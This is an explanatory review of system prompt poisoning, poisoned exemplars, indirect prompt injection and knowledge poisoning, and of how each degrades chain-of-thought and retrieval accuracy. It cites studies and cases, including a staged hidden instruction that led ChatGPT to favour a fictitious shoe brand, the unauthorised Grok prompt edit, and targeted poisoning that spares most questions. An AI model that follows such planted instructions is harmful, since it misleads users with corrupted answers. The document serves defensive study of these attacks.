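# How adversarial instructions degrade chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval-augmented generation in language models

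## What are system prompts, chain-of-thought and retrieval, and how can their instructions be corrupted?

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on all the text before it. Developers use this dependence to get better answers. With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, they ask the model to write out intermediate steps before it gives a result. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), they fetch documents relevant to the question and add them to the model's input, so that it can draw on them as well as on its training. Both techniques operate under a system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation to set the model's task and behaviour.

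An adversary who can change the system prompt can therefore affect how both chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval work. Guo and Cai (2025) formally defined this attack in *System Prompt Poisoning* and tested it on mathematics and programming problems. In one setting, a model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 93.2% to 0.8%, and asking the model to reason step by step did little to restore it.

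### How a prompt is assembled

The input to a deployed model usually comes from several sources. In a tutoring service, for example, the developer writes a system prompt instructing the model to act as a mathematics tutor and to put the final number on its own line. Below that, the developer adds two exemplars, which are solved problems for the model to imitate. The service's software may then insert a few passages from a textbook, and the pupil's question comes last.

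The software joins these parts into one string, and a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the next stage as a product of conditional probabilities. Spelled out for an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, it reads:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

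The model picks each token based on the input x and the tokens it has already written. The system prompt, exemplars, passages and question are all part of x, and the formula does not separate instructions from information. Developers add markers that label the source of each part, and they train many models to rank the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above text the model merely reads. This ranking is known as the instruction hierarchy. But it is a tendency learned in training, so the model can still follow an instruction that appears in text it was only meant to read.

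A system prompt is not always labelled "system". Guo and Cai call a prompt explicit when the developer sends it in a separate field of the programming interface, and implicit when it governs the model without such a field. An application may put its instructions before the user's text. In a long conversation about a repeated task, the opening instruction still governs later turns. Many models also have a default prompt written by their maker, which applies when the developer supplies none.

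How long the system prompt stays in effect depends on how the model is used. In a stateless call, the model has no memory of earlier questions, so the application sends the system prompt again with each one. In a session, earlier turns stay in the input and accumulate after the system prompt, so they can also influence the answer.

### An arithmetic question under chain-of-thought

Suppose the pupil asks, "A school has 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many are left?" If the prompt demands a bare number, the model has to produce "25" at once. Zero-shot CoT adds a short request such as "Let's think step by step". The model then writes that 7 times 12 is 84 and that 84 minus 59 is 25, so the answer is 25. As the formula above shows, each later token depends on the text before it, so once the model has written "84", it only has to subtract 59.

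Few-shot CoT puts worked examples before the question. A developer might include a problem about eggs in trays, with the multiplication and subtraction written out, and the model tends to copy both the layout and the method. This is useful when the method is sound, but Guo and Cai describe a case where it isn't. Their worked examples compare decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. This method correctly finds that 9.8 is larger than 9.7, because the 9s are equal and 8 is greater than 7. It also gets 10.11 and 10.22 right, but it makes 7.18 larger than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. Someone who checked only the answers in the worked examples would not notice the flaw.

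### A factual question under retrieval

As an example of where retrieval helps, suppose a visitor asks the assistant on a town's website when the library closes on Saturdays. Without access to the town's documents, the model may well give a plausible but false hour, an error researchers call hallucination.

Arzanipour and colleagues describe a RAG pipeline that starts with a collection of documents D. Software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings, and stores it in a database. The software converts the visitor's question q in the same way. A retriever then compares the question's embedding with those of the documents and returns the k closest documents, written D_q. With k = 3, it might return the current opening hours, a notice about holiday closures and an old news item about the building. The application combines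 these passages with the question into an augmented query q′ = (q, D_q), and the model G generates the answer y = G(q′). If the page of opening hours gives four o'clock, the model can now give that time in its answer.

This notation omits the system prompt, which nearly every deployed system has. A fuller version would be y = G(s, q, D_q), where s contains instructions for using the passages, such as whether to answer only from them, whether to cite them, and what to do when they disagree. The retriever in this basic design doesn't use s, so corrupting s doesn't affect the search, and the right page still reaches the prompt. The damage happens at the last step, when the model's input contains both the correct closing time and an instruction that opposes the task.

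### Four places where the text can go wrong

An adversary can corrupt a prompt at four points as it is assembled. These points differ in who normally writes the text and in how many questions a single change can affect.

| Place | Who normally writes it | What one change can affect | Usual name of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Every question, until someone restores the text | System prompt poisoning |
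| Exemplars | The developer, or a user who adds some | Mainly questions that resemble them | Poisoned exemplars |
| Retrieved text | Whoever wrote the documents | Questions for which the retriever selects the document | Knowledge poisoning, or indirect prompt injection |
| User's question | The user | That question and perhaps the rest of the session | Prompt injection |

These categories overlap in practice. Exemplars often sit inside the system prompt, and Guo and Cai treat corrupted ones as a form of system prompt poisoning. They compare these with a simpler "brute-force" form, in which the adversary appends an instruction that contradicts the task. Some of their poisoned exemplars give only a wrong answer, while others add reasoning steps that lead to it. They also discuss how errors might spread in a program that scores sentences from gloomy to cheerful. Exemplars that give low scores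 to pleasant sentences about the weather would at first distort only the scores of other sentences about the weather. An adversary who could also submit a few chosen sentences early in a session might tie the low scores to other subjects, such as picnics.

Retrieved text can harm an answer in two ways. Knowledge poisoning plants false content, such as a wrong closing time. Indirect prompt injection plants an instruction in the document and relies on the model treating it as an order. Either could make the library's assistant give the same wrong answer, but a filter that looks for commands would miss the false closing time.

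Chang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)*, tested three of these channels on ChatGPT in April 2025. For user input, they requested a conference review of an attached manuscript containing a hidden instruction, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. This case borders on indirect injection because the hidden text was in a file the user supplied. For retrieval, they altered the code of a professor's personal web page. When they asked about the professor with web search switched on, the model's answer included praise for a fictitious shoe brand, and later in the same session the model favoured that brand over Nike. For the system prompt, they built a shoe adviser using a feature that lets anyone publish a customised version of ChatGPT with standing instructions. It described its function normally when asked what it could do, but favoured the fictitious brand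 when asked for a comparison.

These staged demonstrations, one for each channel, show that the channels were open to attack on a commercial product at that date. They don't measure how often such attacks would succeed, and the models have changed since. As with the shoe adviser, a corrupted system prompt can be hard to spot because it can seem to work normally until someone asks the question it targets.

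### The formal definition and its weakness

Guo and Cai write s_t for the original system prompt, s_p for the poisoned one, and f(s, x) for the model's output when it receives system prompt s and user prompt x. An attack is system prompt poisoning if and only if it finds an s_p for which there is a non-empty set X of user prompts such that

f(s_p, x) ≠ f(s_t, x) for every x in X.

This attack changes the system prompt but not the model or the users' questions. Ordinary prompt injection instead changes the question, x, and leaves the system prompt as it was. A corrupted question affects that question or others like it, while a corrupted system prompt keeps affecting people who have done nothing unusual.

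However, the condition is a very loose definition of an attack. It requires only that the outputs differ, not that the new one be worse, and X may contain a single question. If a developer adds a line asking for metric units and some answers change, the edit meets the condition, as does an edit that corrects a mistake in the old prompt. Most deployed models also choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs on identical text can differ. Unless f is deterministic, even an unchanged prompt could satisfy the inequality.

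In one of Guo and Cai's own results, the formula counts an attack as successful poisoning although the model did better. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, became more accurate in mathematics in one conversational setting after they inserted exemplars with flawed reasoning, rising from 21.2% to 26.0%. The rise could be partly chance, but the formula counts the attack as successful because the outputs changed.

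The condition also doesn't require that whoever changes the instructions lacks the authority to do so. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised the system prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it would assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users complained of a shift to the political right. If the revision altered even one answer, it meets the condition. But xAI was changing its own product, and calling that an attack would make the word useless, even if one objects to the instruction.

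Guo and Cai define poisoning more strictly in prose than in their mathematics. In prose, it means inserting malicious instructions or information in order to degrade results or produce harmful output. They call poisoning "cascading" when it aims to lower accuracy and "holistic" when it aims to produce harmful content such as phishing links. For cascading poisoning, we can state a condition closer to what their experiments measure. Let A(s) be the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly under system prompt s. Poisoning then requires an unauthorised change from s_t to s_p with A(s_p) < A(s_t), by a margin larger than chance would produce. This condition needs a task with right and wrong answers, which is one reason mathematics and code suit the experiments, and it is of little use for assessing a chatbot's politics.

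### Who could alter a system prompt

Guo and Cai's attack requires considerable access. In their threat model, which lists what an adversary can know and do, the adversary can rewrite any part of the system prompt. The adversary knows what the application is for, but doesn't need to know what users will ask or which company supplies the model, and never touches the model's internal parameters. The threat model has two versions. In the looser one, the adversary may also feed in a few prepared questions at the start, as in the picnic example; in the stricter one, the adversary controls no user input.

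They describe active and passive ways to corrupt a system prompt. An active adversary breaks into something that already exists, such as the application that holds the prompt, the connection that carries it to the model, or a software library on which the application depends. For example, a developer may build on a popular framework that uses someone else's code to manage conversation history, and a flaw in that code can expose the prompt even though the developer made no error. A passive adversary publishes something for developers to adopt. An application in an app store, a library with a back door, a ready-made service on a sharing site, or a shared prompt template can arrive already poisoned. A developer who copies a template also copies its exemplars, and a quick reading would not catch exemplars like those with the decimals.

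An attacker can also corrupt a prompt without write access to the finished version. Some developers leave the wording to a prompt optimiser, a program that proposes several versions of a prompt, scores each one on sample questions and builds on the best. Anyone who can tamper with the sample questions, the scores or the written feedback can push the search towards a bad prompt, which the developer then installs because it scored best.

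Malicious instructions take little time to write. Guo and Cai used a second language model, which drafted a direct contradiction in about two seconds and a set of poisoned exemplars in four to six minutes. How realistic the threat is therefore depends mostly on how well organisations guard the text supplied to their models. Guo and Cai base their case for the threat on known types of software vulnerability and do not measure how often attackers gain access.

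### Two cases from deployed systems

The clearest documented case of an unauthorised change involved Grok, and it happened by a route that Guo and Cai's list does not stress. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said in a statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. Users who asked about unrelated matters, such as enterprise software, received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

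xAI reversed the modification, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) records. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It named nobody and did not publish the details of the change. The promise of checks on employees points to an insider, though xAI stopped short of saying so. Nor was this the first time: the company had blamed an unauthorised modification for an earlier incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

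In the incident, one edit affected many unrelated conversations, the distinguishing feature of system prompt poisoning. The incident does not show whether such edits reduce accuracy in mathematics or code. People noticed it because the replies were plainly off-topic, and they would not have noticed an edit that made a tutor's arithmetic slightly worse.

Published system prompts help outsiders check a model's instructions only if they match the prompts in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed part of Grok's system prompt for a run of antisemitic replies, but Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these systems on his weblog, found that the sentence it blamed did not appear in the history of the published prompts. He called the company's manual process for publishing them inadequate. Other companies often did not publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System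 Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as offering no transparency about the system prompts of their frontier systems that month, and DeepSeek and Meta as not disclosing those of their own hosted services.

In the other case, outsiders could apparently have changed the prompt. Lilli, an internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, answers employees' questions using retrieval over the firm's own research. The security company CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that on 28 February 2026 its automated testing agent gained read and write access to Lilli's production database without a password. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and by CodeWall's account an intruder could have rewritten them without releasing new code. CodeWall does not claim that anyone did. It told McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey fixed the vulnerabilities the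 next day.

The agent also found 3.68 million passages from the collection that feeds Lilli's retrieval. CodeWall says these passages were readable, but it explicitly claims write access only for the prompts. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports 95 writable system prompts, whereas CodeWall lists 95 "configs", which include both prompts and model settings. CodeWall also says that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs, though that depends on the installation, because a database can record every write.

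CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a dramatic story. In the commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an outside observer judged the vulnerability credible but thought the evidence did not fully support the claimed scope of the impact. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey acknowledged a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also reported that an investigation with an outside forensics company had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The firm did not mention system prompts in the statement, so it neither confirmed nor denied that they were writable.

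## How much do step-by-step prompting and retrieval help, and how would we know they had stopped?

An attack on the system prompt can only take away help that chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval were already giving. That help depends on the model, the task and, for retrieval, the documents, and it has changed over time. In 2022, asking a model to reason step by step could multiply its arithmetic score, but many recent models write out their steps without being asked.

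### What "think step by step" still adds

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues raised GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 10% to 40% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, according to *BRAID* (2025). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that worked examples did even better on the arithmetic tests that compared the two methods. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which the large gains came on tasks such as symbolic manipulation and logic, and notes that chain-of-thought prompting sometimes lowers accuracy.

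Step-by-step prompting often improves newer models' GSM8K results much less. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models released in 2024. They gave each model the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question after worked examples drawn at random from the dataset.

| Model | Bare question | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples (best result) |
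|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The step-by-step request added 2.3 percentage points for both Qwen2.5 and Mathstral, which its maker trained for mathematics. It added 14.1 points for Llama, a general-purpose model that sometimes answers before working through the problem. In a problem about mixing fruit drinks, Llama first answered "16 liters", calculated the correct 15 a few lines later, and then reverted to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose that problem to show the difference between the models, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

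Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with worked examples than with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that having to imitate someone else's style and format distracts the model from the problem. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached a similar result with a wider range of models. All their prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they measured only what the examples added. The examples helped old or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B, but not strong ones. When the researchers replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", the largest Qwen2.5 model did about as well as before. This doesn't show that such a model would ignore poisoned exemplars, because a coherent wrong method, unlike garbled text, gives the model something to imitate.

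Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts can still help reasoning models, even though training has already taught these models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that CoT prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. On the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% with no CoT prompt, 13.3% with "Let's think step by step" and 43.3% with worked examples.

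However, when these models were given only the question, many of their outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. In those runs, the step-by-step request probably triggered reasoning that the model should have done anyway, so the result may be weak evidence about models that reason reliably. The effect also varied widely. An 8-billion-parameter model in the same study fell from 36.7% to 3.3% on the AIME with the step-by-step request, or from eleven correct answers to one.

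Reasoning itself remains valuable. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) asks models to sort astronomical observations into five classes, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.6% with its built-in reasoning on and 48.9% with it off. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) contains 769 questions on quantum science from existing course materials. Reasoning models answered more of them correctly at higher reasoning settings, with a marked drop at the lowest. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models on seven benchmarks. It divides the gain in accuracy by the ratio of tokens generated with reasoning to those generated without it, so a gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1. AIME 2025 had the highest average score and programming problems also averaged above 1, while questions that mainly test recall scored poorly.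 Wani, Dholakia and Ellison work for Lenovo, which sells the hardware that runs such models, though most of their accuracy figures come from an outside evaluator.

When a model reasons without being asked, an experimenter has to switch off that built-in reasoning to measure how much it helps. Comparing prompts with and without "think step by step" measures only the effect of the phrase.

### Where retrieval helps mathematics and code

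The assistant on the town's website needed retrieval because it didn't have the library's closing time. A word problem about pencils already contains every fact needed to solve it, so extra passages may only make it harder. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*. With CoT alone, the model solved 82.1% of GSM8K. When software also placed five passages of mathematics in the prompt, accuracy fell to 75.8%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it fell from 44.2% to 42.4%.

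Shakya and colleagues then let the model decide when to search, and accuracy rose to 83.2% and 50.6%. When asked to factor an expression containing x⁴ + 4, the model without retrieval assumed that this part could not be factored and got the answer wrong. It got the answer right when it used retrieval to look up the identity x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). But by the researchers' count, searching on MATH-500 helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from problems where the model never searched, perhaps because the new prompt changed how it worked.

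The model correctly answered 63.7% of the problems it attempted without searching, and Shakya and colleagues take this as a sign that it searches when it needs to. Some of that accuracy must reflect selection, because the model searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest, so the problems it attempted without searching were easier on average.

The choice of documents can reverse the result. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, gave three models either web pages about mathematics or "thinking traces", another model's written reasoning on other problems. They tested the models on the 60 AIME questions from 2025 and 2026 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

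| Test and model | No retrieval | Web pages on mathematics | Thinking traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5 | 86.7% | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| AIME, GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% | 63.3% | 85.0% |
| AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 57.4% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9% | 37.6% | 58.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 39.6% | 48.0% |

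Web pages about mathematics are a poor match for programming questions, so their effect on LiveCodeBench is unsurprising, but they also lowered all three AIME scores. The traces raised every score in the table, and the weakest model gained the most. GPT-5's five-point gain on the AIME is three questions out of 60. The paper reports its gains as relative percentages, which look larger. For example, its best result for Gemini, a rise from 53.3% to 83.3% with rewritten traces, is a gain of 30 percentage points but is reported as 56.3%.

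Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, gave models retrieved documentation for coding problems and varied how much of it was relevant. Going from none to all of it raised the share of working programs by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with as much as 60 for factual questions. A model can copy a factual answer from the retrieved text, but it has to apply documentation correctly to write a working program. In one case, the model called a date function described in the documentation but did not import its module, a mistake it did not make without the documentation. On one test, one model solved 12.6% of the problems only when it had no documents. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o-mini, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

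### Three things that "weakened" can mean

Someone who reports that poisoning weakens chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting may mean that accuracy with CoT falls, that CoT raises accuracy by less than it did before, or that CoT restores little of the accuracy lost to poisoning. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Let A(s, aid) be the accuracy A(s) when the model has an aid such as CoT or retrieval, and A(s, no aid) the accuracy without it. The uplift is the difference:

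U(s) = A(s, aid) − A(s, no aid)

To measure restoration, we can define a recovery fraction, where s_t and s_p are again the clean and poisoned prompts:

R = [A(s_p, aid) − A(s_p, no aid)] / [A(s_t, no aid) − A(s_p, no aid)]

The numerator is the uplift under the poisoned prompt, and the denominator is the accuracy the unaided model lost to poisoning. R is 0 if the aid restores none of that lost accuracy and 1 if it restores all of it. R is negative if the aid lowers accuracy further, and greater than 1 if it raises accuracy above what the model achieved with a clean prompt and no aid.

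Suppose an adversary poisons the mathematics tutor and a researcher measures its accuracy in all four conditions. The figures are invented.

| System prompt | Without CoT | With CoT | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Poisoned | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Accuracy with CoT has halved, from 80% to 40%, but CoT adds ten points under either prompt. The poisoning therefore made the tutor's answers worse in general without reducing the uplift from CoT. The recovery fraction is 10/40, or 25%, so a pupil who asks for step-by-step reasoning gets back a quarter of the accuracy the tutor lost.

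The measures can also diverge in other ways. If CoT raised the poisoned tutor's accuracy from 30% to 55%, accuracy with CoT would still be 25 points below its level under the clean prompt, but uplift would have risen from 10 points to 25. If CoT instead raised a tutor's accuracy from 60% to 85% under the clean prompt and from 50% to 58% under the poisoned one, uplift would have dropped from 25 points to 8, although CoT would recover 80% of the loss.

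A study that leaves out a condition can't tell these cases apart. A reader who saw only the CoT scores, 80% clean and 40% poisoned, would probably conclude that CoT had stopped working. With only the poisoned scores, 30% without CoT and 40% with it, CoT appears to help, but the reader can't tell whether it helped more before the poisoning. Adding the clean score without CoT to these two is enough to calculate R, but a study needs all four scores to calculate the change in uplift and so determine whether poisoning weakens an aid.

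The distinction affects how to read Guo and Cai's finding that step-by-step reasoning restored little accuracy, because that finding is about recovery. A model that already scores 93.2% under a clean prompt can gain at most 6.8 points from CoT. If poisoning cut its score to 0.8% and CoT then added five points, CoT would have recovered only about 5% of the lost accuracy, even though the uplift might be as large as it was without poisoning.

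### Keeping the four cells comparable

The baseline prompt, without the aid, needs a precise definition. Pushkin and colleagues and Shakya and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and got similar scores with zero-shot CoT, 81.4% and 82.1%. But the first team found an uplift of 14.1 points and the second found 38.4, probably because their baselines differed. Pushkin and colleagues gave the model only the problem and didn't restrict the form of its answer, while Shakya and colleagues instructed it to produce exactly one final answer in a set format. Many models write out some steps unless the prompt discourages it.

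Scoring can create an apparent effect too. With one worked example, the same Qwen2.5 solutions scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own format and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a single number. Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in widely used scoring software, which had understated zero-shot CoT's scores. A poisoned system prompt may change the layout of answers as well as their content, and a scorer that accepts only one format would then count correct answers as errors caused by the attack.

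Length limits matter because reasoning takes up tokens. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini questions about company finances, either in a single call or with added planning and checking. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the extra steps cut accuracy from 18% to 0.1% because planning left no room for an answer. With 1,500 tokens, they raised accuracy from 20.6% to 24%. The same effect may partly explain the gains that Arabzadeh and colleagues report for Gemini. In the one problem they describe in detail, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval broke off mid-sentence.

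A change in uplift is also harder to measure than a change in accuracy, because it combines the random error of four scores. With 250 questions per cell and the tutor's figures from the table, the 95% margin on the difference between the two uplifts is about 11 points if the four samples are independent, so a study of that size could easily miss the complete loss of a ten-point uplift. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the margin falls to about 5 points, and using the same questions in every cell usually narrows it further.

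Tests of retrieval should use the same passages under both system prompts, which is easy when the retriever doesn't read the system prompt. Retrieval may still hurt performance under the clean prompt, as it did when Shakya and colleagues added passages to every GSM8K problem and lost 6.3 points. If retrieval then also failed to help under a poisoned prompt, the attack would not be the cause.

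## How far does accuracy fall in mathematics, coding and logic when the system prompt is poisoned?

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash solved 466 of 500 competition mathematics problems with a clean system prompt, but only four with a poisoned one. The result comes from the later version of Guo and Cai's study, which they wrote with Li. They took the problems from MATH, a collection that ranges from basic algebra to precalculus, and added a programming test called HumanEval. For each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, the model writes a short Python function from a description, and a program runs the code against a set of tests.

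Guo and Cai tested three kinds of poisoning on four model settings. The poisoned prompts directly contradicted the task, gave examples with wrong answers, or gave examples with flawed reasoning. They also compared explicit with implicit system prompts, and questions sent separately with questions sent in a continuing conversation. The table shows Gemini's results with an explicit prompt and separate questions. The counts in it are calculated from the percentages.

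| System prompt | MATH accuracy | Correct out of 500 | HumanEval accuracy | Correct out of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2% | 466 | 95.7% | 157 |
| Direct contradiction | 0.8% | 4 | 8.5% | 14 |
| Exemplars with wrong answers | 2.4% | 12 | 15.2% | 25 |
| Exemplars with flawed reasoning | 1.8% | 9 | 17.7% | 29 |

Direct contradiction cut accuracy by 92.4 percentage points in mathematics and 87.2 in programming. Chance can't explain falls that large, but it could explain some of the differences between the attacks. The two exemplar attacks differ by only four tasks on HumanEval, so the results don't show that flawed reasoning does less damage than wrong answers. Direct contradiction left 14 working programs and flawed reasoning left 29, a gap that chance would rarely produce. In mathematics, all three attacks left so few correct answers that ranking them has little practical use.

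A model that scores near zero may still be able to solve the problems. Most MATH problems ask for a particular number or expression, so a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly will almost never match it by accident. In a simpler example from the earlier version of the study, a poisoned prompt tells a model that rates sentences from 0 to 1 to lower every score by 0.3. Most of the ratings would then be wrong, but anyone who knew about the instruction could add the 0.3 back. This doesn't help a pupil who receives a wrong answer, but it matters to anyone trying to repair the answers, because a repair can use whatever ability the model still has.

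The exemplar results are more surprising. In the earlier version, Guo and Cai concluded that exemplars with wrong answers affect only related questions, which keeps the number affected small. On MATH, such exemplars left 97.6% of answers wrong, across subjects as different as geometry and probability. Two questions may be related enough if both are mathematics problems. The poisoned prompt in the earlier version's illustration also instructs the model to treat the examples as its criterion. If the MATH prompts did the same, that instruction may have contributed to the errors, and separating its effect from that of the exemplars would require testing the same exemplars without it.

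### Why code lost less than mathematics

Direct contradiction reduced the number of correct answers by 99% in mathematics and 91% in programming. Flawed reasoning reduced it by 98% and 82%. Guo and Cai did not test why the drop was larger in mathematics, but differences between the two benchmarks could explain it.

A HumanEval task describes what the function must do and often gives a few sample inputs with the correct outputs. The adversary can't alter these samples because they arrive with the question, so they may counteract the corrupted examples in the system prompt. A MATH problem normally has nothing comparable. Scoring could also matter, because a function with a mistake still counts as correct if none of the tests triggers the mistake, whereas a wrong final answer in mathematics is marked wrong. Measuring the fall again without the samples in the HumanEval descriptions would show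 how much protection they give.

The earlier version of the study complicates any general claim that code is more resistant. Guo and Cai tested flawed reasoning on logic questions, decimal comparisons and software vulnerability detection, and the attack worked best on vulnerability detection. They suggest that models are easier to mislead when a task has no clear sequence of steps, as when a program might contain any of many kinds of fault. The reasoning in their poisoned exemplars covered only how a program creates and destroys its variables. A model that copies this method will overlook faults elsewhere, and nothing in the question prompts it to look further. Writing a short function from a description is a much more tightly specified task, so both findings can be right.

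### What happens over a long conversation

When users send separate questions, the same poisoned system prompt accompanies each one, so every user is equally exposed. Guo and Cai found that the attack also persisted in continuing conversations when they checked at 100, 300 and 500 turns, although the text accumulating between the system prompt and the latest question might have weakened it.

How demanding such a check is depends on what the application does with the conversation history. In the earlier version, Guo and Cai imitated a conversation by placing the previous five rounds of questions and answers before each new question, with a summary of anything older as one more round. The model therefore reads roughly as much text at turn 500 as at turn 10, and the system prompt stays near the question. An application that keeps the whole transcript would put more text between them.

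Accuracy fell less in continuing conversations than with separate questions, and in the GPT-3.5-turbo case described earlier it rose slightly. In the earlier version of the study, however, exemplars with wrong answers were more effective as an attack in conversations. Guo and Cai attributed that earlier result to the conversation history amplifying the poisoned examples, as in the attack that spread low scores from sunny days to picnics.

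These findings need not conflict, because previous answers in a conversation also serve as examples. Five wrong answers from a tutor reinforce the pattern set by the poisoned exemplars, while mostly correct answers, perhaps to easy early questions, weaken it. Researchers could test this by keeping the poisoned system prompt fixed and varying how many previous answers are wrong. Until someone does, the milder losses are weak evidence that a long conversation protects the user.

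### Logic, vulnerability detection and decimals

MATH and HumanEval don't test logic separately. Guo and Cai's only evidence on logic comes from the earlier version of their work, which used questions from LogiQA 2.0, a logical reasoning benchmark. They tested vulnerability detection with Drebin, which is better known as a collection of malicious Android applications, and had another language model write the decimal comparisons. They also tested how well models classify spam and rate emotions in sentences.

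Direct contradiction worked on all five tasks, with both explicit and implicit prompts. When the poisoned prompt said the code had no vulnerabilities, the model missed ones it had previously found. It answered "True" to every assertion when told that all assertions were true. Guo and Cai think such instructions succeed because they are clear, easy to carry out and contain nothing a model would refuse to do.

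The exemplars with flawed logic demonstrated a less obvious mistake, which was to judge each part of an assertion separately and ignore whether the parts supported one another. For example, someone might argue that rain makes roads wet and this road is wet, so it must have rained. Both premises may be true, but a burst pipe could also have made the road wet. A model that checks only the individual statements would accept the conclusion.

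Guo and Cai tested exemplars with wrong answers on only two models, and did not test them on logic or vulnerability detection. They tested flawed reasoning on five models, but only with explicit prompts and separate questions.

They also reported these results as symbols instead of accuracies. Each symbol stands for "highly effective", "partly effective" or "not effective". The table doesn't include the number of questions, the scores before and after poisoning, or the cutoffs between these grades.

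With such a grade, a model that followed the poisoned examples perfectly could score anywhere from about 55% to 100% on the decimal task, depending on which pairs the researchers chose. The flawed method, which makes 7.18 larger than 7.8, always gives the right answer when both numbers have two digits after the point. When the whole numbers match but one number has one digit after the point and the other has two, the method is wrong for about 45% of possible pairs. Similarly, a model that always answers "True" scores 50% on a test in which half the assertions are true.

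An attack can control a model's behaviour completely in these tasks without bringing accuracy close to the 0.8% seen in mathematics. The symbols are evidence that poisoning changed answers in logic and vulnerability detection, but they can't be used to estimate how many points accuracy fell or to compare logic with mathematics.

### Poisoning that spares most questions

If a poisoned system prompt makes a mathematics tutor get 99% of its answers wrong, users will soon complain, so an adversary who wants the prompt to stay in use would do better to corrupt only a few chosen answers. Pham and Le (2026) built prompts that do this in *PARASITE*. They imagine an adversary who publishes such a prompt on a sharing site, where someone downloads it as, say, a history tutor. They report that the attack lowers scores on chosen questions by up to 70%, with minimal damage to the model's general abilities.

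The detailed results here come from the paper's earlier version, *SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025). Pham and Le began with general-knowledge questions that each model answered correctly under a handwritten system prompt, using 100 for each open model and ten for each of two OpenAI models. For each of these target questions, they produced a poisoned system prompt, at an estimated cost of about two dollars, and tested it on 100 new paraphrases of the target and 1,000 other questions. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for sharing some words with the correct answer.

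| Model | Target questions, handwritten prompt | Target questions, poisoned prompt | Other questions, handwritten prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
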